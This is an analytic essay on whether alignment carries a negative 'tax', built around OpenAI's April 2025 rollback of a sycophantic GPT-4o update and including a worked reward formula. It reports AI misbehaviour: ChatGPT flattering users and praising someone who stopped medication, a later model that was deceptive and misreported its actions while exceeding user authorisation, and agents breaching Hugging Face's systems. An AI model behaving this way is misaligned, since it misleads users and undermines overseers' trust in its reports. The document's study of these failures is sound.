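# Sycophancy and the April 2025 GPT-4o rollback as evidence against a negative alignment tax

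## What a negative alignment tax is, and why sycophancy tests it

Sycophancy in a chatbot means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. For example, a chatbot might apologise and change a correct answer because the user insists it is wrong, or congratulate a user who plans to put his savings into a weak business idea. Researchers call it social sycophancy when the flattery concerns a person's conduct or self-image, where there may be no factually correct answer. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

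The episode bears on an older argument about whether making AI safe puts developers at a disadvantage. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend and in people's interests. Many researchers expected an aligned system to cost more or work less well than an unaligned one, and called the difference the alignment tax. If the tax is high, developers who align their systems lose ground to those who don't. Others argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment can make a system perform better. Developers would then gain by adopting it whether or not they care about safety. Sycophancy is a hard case for this view because people may enjoy an honest assistant less than a flattering one.

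### The alignment tax and its three kinds

The usual definition of an alignment tax comes from LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Its reference entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as any extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes from aligning a system, relative to an unaligned alternative. The entry's best case is "No Tax", where aligning the system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. The worst case is "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all the performance.

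In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax exists when a model scores Z on some capability before alignment and a lower Z′ after it. Researchers had usually measured this as points lost on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Leike preferred a measure that converts into money: how much extra computing must the developer spend, each time the model answers, to bring Z′ back up to Z? If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. (His next example contains a slip. A model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing, a tax of 30% and not the 40% he gives.)

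A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment before release, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before release. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product, but by the time Leike wrote, it could do the same job in three because it could reuse much of the data and code.

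Leike's reasons for wanting a low tax are largely commercial. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because switching is easy and customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor whose model performs better at it. In his example, OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

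### Training on human preferences

Most of the evidence about the tax concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is also usually suspected of causing sycophancy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3.

The team hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings, a form of preference data, on 33,000 prompts to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language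 model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The score estimates labellers' approval. It tracks truth only as far as labellers notice errors and mark them down, so the same procedure can teach both helpfulness and flattery. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer.

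### The results behind the optimism

Ouyang and colleagues found both a tax and a large gain in the same model. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. But RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The team recovered part of the loss by mixing ordinary text, like that used to train GPT-3, into the last stage of training. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt; higher is better.

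| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1 score) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU score) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, picking a sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, whether one statement follows from another (% correct) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

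So the same model showed a positive tax on some tests and a negative tax on others. Its DROP score stayed at little more than half the old level even after the repair, while its RTE score rose without any repair. Ouyang and colleagues still judged RLHF a low-tax technique, partly because the fine-tuning runs for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Leike gave more weight to what customers preferred. Base models, which have only learnt to predict text, are hard to use, and he put the tax on "usability" well below zero for most purposes, though he noted that this didn't account for refusals of legitimate requests.

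Anthropic, a rival developer, reported better results. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to models of many sizes and tested them on trivia, common sense and story completion. They answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no" for large models. Models below roughly 10 billion parameters got worse, but those with 13 and 52 billion improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed level when it did.

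Their detailed results are more modest. Large models did get better at programming after RLHF, but adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt helped slightly more. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size. There was also a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters who judged helpfulness alone preferred a model trained only to be helpful over one trained to be both. Bai and colleagues expected that caution "may cut into model performance on the margin", even in larger models.

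RLHF raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the raters had instructions to choose answers that were both helpful and honest. But Bai and colleagues warned that training stops penalising errors once they become too subtle for the raters to notice, and they did not expect RLHF to be the best route to an honest model.

Later work still found alignment taxes. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports one case where a gain in preference came with a drop of about 12.3 percentage points on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. Using different reward criteria for different kinds of questions reduced the loss. All these models are old by the standards of 2026, so although their scores help us understand the earlier optimism, we can't use them to determine the alignment tax for a developer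 today.

### The 2024 argument and its critics

Cameron Berg and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, built on Anthropic's result. They define a negative tax as one where a system is more capable because of its alignment properties, and they think this is better than the "No Tax" that LessWrong's entry treats as the best case. Their reasoning is strategic. Enormous sums are already pulling the industry towards more powerful AI. A developer can leave out a safety technique that merely carries no tax, but would lose out by leaving out one that makes the model better.

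Berg and colleagues' leading example of a negative alignment tax is RLHF. It makes models less toxic and dangerous, and the major labs adopted it because it also improves task performance and conversation. Berg and colleagues grant that it is imperfect and probably will not scale to much stronger systems. They are more excited about prosocial AI, meaning systems that predict and give weight to others' interests, because they think people prefer to deal with systems they can trust. They support this with ideas from psychology, such as empathy and theory of mind, but give no performance results. They also cite process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Their evidence is OpenAI's o1 model, which did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. A commenter pointed out that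 OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its documentation that it trained o1 this way.

They accept that a developer may still have to choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment. In their account, a good technique moves the whole trade-off curve, so the developer chooses among better options. This matters for sycophancy because RLHF could make a model much better than its base version in every respect and still leave its developer to decide how much flattery to allow.

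Readers on LessWrong raised several objections. One argued that the tax can't be lower than zero, because a developer indifferent to safety can use any technique that makes a model more capable and drop the safety part. For example, the developer could tell raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, which would probably increase capability. Anthropic's finding about models trained only for helpfulness supports this argument. Berg and colleagues conceded that labelling whole techniques as negative-tax may be too simple, since a slight change in implementation could produce misaligned behaviour. They instead distinguished techniques that by their nature improve alignment and capability together from techniques that can serve either purpose. They suspect that most techniques of the first kind are still undiscovered.

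Another reader complained that "alignment tax" mixes three quantities:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) than the nearest dangerous one
- how much harder the AI that people are likely to build becomes on condition that it is safe
- how much, on average, effort spent on alignment detracts from AI's usefulness.

Alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if safe transformative AI remained harder to build than dangerous transformative AI. The authors agreed and replied that this was why they valued techniques that improve safety and capability together over capability gains that are only a byproduct of alignment research.

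Another objection was that a lab's alignment budget is still a tax if the same money could buy more capability elsewhere. The authors answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. A further objection was that an agent pursuing goal A must do worse at A if it also has to serve goal B. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, replied that designers should make other agents' interests part of the agent's own goals.

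One reader commented that "useful" and "aligned" measure similar things in this context, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. If so, RLHF may seem to improve alignment without reducing performance because human approval is used to measure both. Another critic objected that RLHF only removes behaviour that people can recognise as bad. Both objections apply to flattery, because it can raise approval and the person receiving it may not recognise it.

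### Three readings of the claim

People who speak of a negative alignment tax may mean that some alignment techniques benefit developers overall, that alignment does so on average, or that it does so generally enough that market incentives will lead developers to align their models. These claims need very different evidence.

One good example is enough to show that some alignment techniques improve performance on balance. The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is arguably such an example, at least if usability counts as performance. Berg and colleagues mostly argue for this claim about some techniques.

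To show that alignment is beneficial on average, one would need to add up the gains and losses from everything a developer would have to adopt. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay addressed to policymakers in Washington, claims that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". It supports this with a list of ten papers, but favourable examples cannot establish an average. Four of the ten concern better performance at mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning, which is quite different from telling a user that his business idea is weak. Another, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, describes how averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF preserves more of its original ability, which reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

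The claim about the market is the one that matters for policy, because if it holds, laws and subsidies have little to add. AE Studio comes close to making this claim when it predicts that the "tax" narrative will fade and that alignment will become the competitively necessary choice. But it also concedes that not every technique pays for itself, and it asks the government for grants, computing credits and preferential contracts, which would be unnecessary if the market supplied alignment on its own.

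If making a chatbot more honest reliably lost its developer users, sycophancy would be a clear counterexample, but some alignment techniques could still have a negative tax. The average tax would rise by an amount nobody has measured. The counterexample would refute only the universal version of the market claim, that every alignment property has a negative tax and competition will therefore supply them all. AE Studio explicitly rejects that premise. The weaker claim that the market will supply most of what matters could still be true, but the more important the exception, the less credible that claim becomes. Honesty towards users is a large exception, and it would come from RLHF, the technique the optimists put first.

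### Which measure, and aligned to what

Whether sycophancy is a counterexample at all depends on what one measures. A developer could compare an honest and a flattering version of the same model by

- benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions each version gets right (flattery costs points here only if the test includes someone to flatter, for instance a user who insists on a wrong answer)
- immediate rating, such as a thumbs-up, which people usually give before they have acted on the advice
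- daily return, the share of users who come back on a given day
- long-run retention, whether they are still customers months later, when the advice has had time to turn out well or badly
- profit after liabilities, meaning revenue less the cost of lawsuits, fines and lost reputation.

Companies can compare ratings and return visits through A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, the groups should not differ systematically in anything else, so a large enough gap between them is due to the version they used. But a two-week test doesn't measure later effects or behaviour that the company doesn't log. If someone quarrels with his family on a chatbot's advice and then comes back to talk about it, the test counts that return visit like any other.

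Whether an alignment tax is positive or negative can depend on the time horizon alone. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax by its effect on a company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. If a flattering model won users for a year and brought lawsuits the year after, honesty would have been a tax under that definition, but over three years it might have left the company better off.

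It also matters what the developer is trying to align the model to. Ouyang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguished between a user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. They also noted that a business that builds on a model may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, "which is not necessarily what end-users want".

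If alignment means pleasing the user, a flattering model that people rate highly is the better aligned one. The alignment tax on immediate ratings is then negative by definition, which makes the optimists' claim true but empty. If alignment instead means serving the user's interests, flattery is a failure of alignment, and honesty may well lower ratings. Whether honesty also reduces daily visits, long-term business or profit is an empirical question that ratings alone cannot settle.

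## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

OpenAI explained what went wrong with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a third account, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so it matters which claims come from named sources.

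### From release to withdrawal

The dates of the rollout and rollback below are OpenAI's. The quotations come from posts on X by Sam Altman, its chief executive.

| Date in 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout. Altman announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day he concedes that "it glazes too much" and promises a fix. |
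| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watches early usage and feedback. By Sunday it concludes that the model's behaviour falls short, and late that night it changes the model's standing instructions. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman reports that all free users are back on the previous version and that paying users will follow. OpenAI publishes its first post. |
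| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second post. |

Users had little warning that the model's personality would change. OpenAI's release notes for 25 April mention memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates Altman's remark about "glazing", slang for lavish flattery, to release day. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reported that users posted examples on social media the following weekend.

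The Sunday-night fix changed the system prompt, the instructions the developer puts before every conversation. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies from before and after the fix in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" were replaced with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

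Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the old wording didn't cause the sycophancy, and other observers reported that the phrase had been there for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company replaced the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relays an explanation from former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its parameters, and a developer can't simply switch it off with instructions.

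### Examples of the flattery

One user gave ChatGPT a variant of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In this version, the user had saved a toaster at the expense of some cows and cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to [them] in the moment" and that the choice wasn't wrong (CNN, 2025).

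Another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." Gerken noted in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that this was one person's account on Reddit, and OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

A third user asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted the reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the user's post, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

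People chose to publish these conversations because they were extreme, and some users were plainly trying to make the model look silly. So the examples show how far the flattery could go but not how often it occurred. OpenAI has confirmed the general pattern, and its second post adds that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", which is more serious than excessive praise. Neither post gives a rate, such as the share of conversations affected.

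### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines them in a single model and evaluates the result.

The training follows the same broad order as InstructGPT's, but uses several reward signals instead of a single reward model. With these signals, OpenAI tries to measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the final model's behavior.

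The April update combined changes meant to improve the model, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the sycophancy. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

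This diagnosis is plausible but tentative. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight the thumbs data had. Nor does it report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to check whether the flattery disappeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more definitely that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't say who told them this.

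The two posts also differ on whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. In the first, OpenAI described learning from this feedback as part of how it normally shapes its models, and said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it described the feedback as an additional signal introduced in the April update. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback less directly, for instance to choose training examples, but it hasn't explained the difference.

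### The four checks before launch

Offline evaluations, one of four kinds of check in OpenAI's release process, are sets of test prompts that the company can run without live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update "generally looked good", including those on behaviour, but none of the offline evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

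That gap was strange because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Nolan quotes its statement that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on them emotionally, but it hadn't made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

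Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The two concerns overlap, since excessive praise is largely a matter of tone.

Safety evaluations were the checks that could formally block a launch. They mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception too, but mainly to track overall progress. For potentially frontier models, it adds tests for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and it has people try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI reports no separate safety results for the April update, but the update evidently passed.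 Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI tried out on users the versions that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A user who wants to hear that his business plan is brilliant isn't malicious, so the blocking tests were not mainly aimed at this kind of flattery.

The last check was an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns in these tests, and the results "seemed to indicate" that people liked the model. But the test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learnt to flatter will score well on that measure because of the fault the test should catch.

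### Why the user data prevailed

The update had good evaluations and A/B results, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded positively, and has since said this was "the wrong call".

The testers had only an impression that the model was "slightly off", and OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have measured the difference from the previous version. The launch process also did not formally treat a problem with the model's personality as a reason to block a release. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the decision to launch was typical of the profession. He estimates that a release involves something like hundreds of separate signals, most of them quantitative, and says that researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over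 gut feelings.

User preference had also been enough to justify an earlier release. In August 2024 OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", and admitted in the release notes that it couldn't yet explain in detail how the answers differed.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product. He said this was controversial at the time because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update. Engineers had built many candidate versions and chosen a handful for A/B testing. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to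 come back to it daily.

The finding about daily return matters most to the question of whether honesty reduces engagement, and it comes entirely from those four people. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it measures in A/B tests but hasn't published what they showed for HH, so nobody outside the company can check the finding. There is no particular reason to doubt the employees, since they agree with one another and their account fits OpenAI's statement that the test results were positive.

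The newspaper also reports a clearer warning than the one OpenAI describes. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed it on Slack without putting it in the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". By OpenAI's account, it overlooked a fault it had no means of detecting, but if the employees are right, some staff had identified the fault before launch and the company still gave more weight to the figures.

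Neither account shows that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI suspected this, but he disagrees. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories, and he says that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Even if that is true of the people who train the models, a developer may still end up with the more engaging model if it chooses between finished versions using A/B tests that measure whether users return each day.

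### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to the late-March version, known internally as GG. OpenAI described this version as having "more balanced" behaviour, but Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them.

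In March 2025, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said these emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before.

OpenAI could have rolled back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who give no source for this, it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its 27 March release notes, OpenAI did claim better coding and problem-solving, and a model that feels "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". So removing more of the flattery by rolling back further would have meant giving up some capability. But this tradeoff arose because OpenAI had trained the flattery and the capability gains into the same model. It doesn't show that a less flattering model has to be worse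 at mathematics, and given more time, OpenAI could presumably have trained one that wasn't.

### How much the A/B result can show

HH reportedly did better on daily return, as one would expect of a more flattering version if honesty reduces engagement. But the result is weak evidence that honesty has this effect, for several reasons.

No one has published the size of the effect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny improvement would have interested a product team. If an extra 0.2% of them returned on a given day, that would be a million people. An effect of that size would imply a much smaller alignment tax than, say, a 5% loss of daily users, and the employees' account is compatible with either.

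The test was also short. OpenAI hasn't said how long it ran, but the April update came only four weeks after the March one, so a test that began after the March release must have lasted less than four weeks. In its first post, OpenAI blamed itself for not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

We also don't know why people came back. HH differed from its predecessor in memory, problem-solving and manner, and people may have returned more often because it remembered their projects. To isolate the effect of flattery, OpenAI would have needed two versions that differed in nothing else. In an ordinary A/B test, the control group keeps the current product, which here would have been GG. If OpenAI followed that practice, it compared a very flattering model with a somewhat flattering one, so we can't tell from the result how an honest model would have done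 against either.

People complained publicly about the same behavior that test users had liked. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist quoted by Nolan, compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola that won taste tests and then provoked a public outcry. She guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons, but that people get sick of flattery when it is everywhere. If she is right, a flattering model's advantage should shrink as people get used to it, and an honest model might keep more users in the long run.

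Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that the critics were typical. Developers on Twitter are a small minority of ChatGPT's users, and he finds it plausible that the average user loves validation. In his view, the critics objected to clumsy sycophancy rather than to sycophancy itself, because the model flattered so heavily that people who know AI well saw through it. If he is right, a subtler model could keep the extra visits without causing an outcry. Companies would then still lose users by making their models honest, and public criticism would restrain only obvious flattery.

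Usage figures for ordinary users might help to decide between Piper and Goedecke, but OpenAI hasn't released any. It monitored early usage over the weekend of 26 April and reported only that the model's behaviour wasn't meeting its expectations. Even full figures would have limited value, because the episode lasted about three and a half days by Lambert's count, far too short to see whether people were leaving. The backlash shows that conspicuous flattery can quickly damage a company's reputation, but not that it loses customers.

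I would therefore put the lesson of the case quite narrowly.

 

Over a few weeks, users can prefer a model that its developer considers misaligned, and a developer that has no test for the fault may release the model because users prefer it.

### The promised changes and GPT-6.1 Astra

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and to let people choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it can still reward sycophancy, because a person can be happy for years with an assistant that never tells him he is wrong.

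OpenAI made its more important commitments in the second post. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and formally treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds to block a launch. It would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release, and to explain known limitations when it announced an update. OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

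In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another of its models, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company did this because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test. OpenAI had planned to release this update to its flagship GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises the reasons, partly from a Wall Street Journal report. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

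This time OpenAI did block a launch over behaviour, and deception was one of the grounds it had named in May 2025. But the circumstances were quite different from those of HH. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. So the people who wanted to hold it back had measurements to support them. The company was also under heavy scrutiny that summer, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the reports mentions an A/B test that favoured the model, and they don't show whether OpenAI would now hold back an update that users love if a few testers found it too flattering.

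Rai does, however, quote Jain, the safety head, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before the work is done. The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to continue when it should have asked permission, and Jain said the right balance was difficult to find.

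The block delayed the product but did not end it. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presented as its most capable model for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an update than they would have under the planned October launch, a delay of the kind Jan Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. Some of that delay may have had another cause, since OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems that autumn and had only recently resumed it.

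## Why rewarding user approval produces agreement

OpenAI partly blamed the April update's sycophancy on a new reward for thumbs-up ratings, which it believes weakened the signal that had kept flattery down. A standard formula shows how a new reward can have this effect even when honest answers still score higher.

### The reward formula

During RLHF a developer wants high-scoring answers, but doesn't want the model to change too much, because unlimited pursuit of an imperfect score tends to produce strange text. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible solution is

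P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer
- P_old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and P_new(y | x) is the probability after training
- r(x, y) is the reward for the answer
- β is the price of drift (the smaller it is, the more the rewards change the model)
- exp(z) is e to the power z, with e about 2.718
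- Z(x) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof, which differentiates the quantity to be maximised with respect to each answer's probability and sets the result to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one plus r/β plus a constant. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution. It long predates chatbots, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

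Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. The larger the gap, the rarer the lower-scoring answer becomes, but it doesn't disappear.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user presents a flawed plan. The starting model gives an honest answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 30%. The primary reward is 1.0 for honesty and 0.4 for flattery, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for honesty and 0.8 for flattery. The developer takes a weighted average of the two rewards, and β is 0.2.

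| Weight on thumbs | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 17% |
| two-thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 44% |

With a weight of 0.5, for instance, flattery scores 0.15 less than honesty. Dividing this difference by β gives −0.75, and exp(−0.75) is 0.47. The odds of flattery were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.47 reduces them to 0.20, a probability of 17%.

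The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one only when the weight on the thumbs reward exceeds two-thirds. But smaller weights also make flattery more common, because they narrow the gap between the two scores. At a weight of 0.5, flattery is already eight times as common as it was without the thumbs reward. A developer who checked only the ranking would see nothing wrong, because the honest answer still scores higher at that weight.

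Stronger optimization amplifies whichever behavior the reward already favors. Halving β to 0.1 reduces flattery from 17% to 9% at a weight of 0.5, but increases it from 44% to 59% at a weight of 0.8.

The example also assumes that the thumbs reward takes weight away from the primary one. If the developer kept the primary reward at full strength and added half the thumbs reward, flattery would reach only about 4%. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights or how it combines its signals, so we can't use the example to estimate how much flattery the thumbs data caused.

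### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta has published a similar live experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on an answer. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with 0, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more.

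The scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16% respectively, although its nominal weight had not changed. Han and colleagues think some such trade-off is unavoidable with a fixed amount of optimization. The answers became more cheerful, and the extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also began to say goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said it turn after turn.

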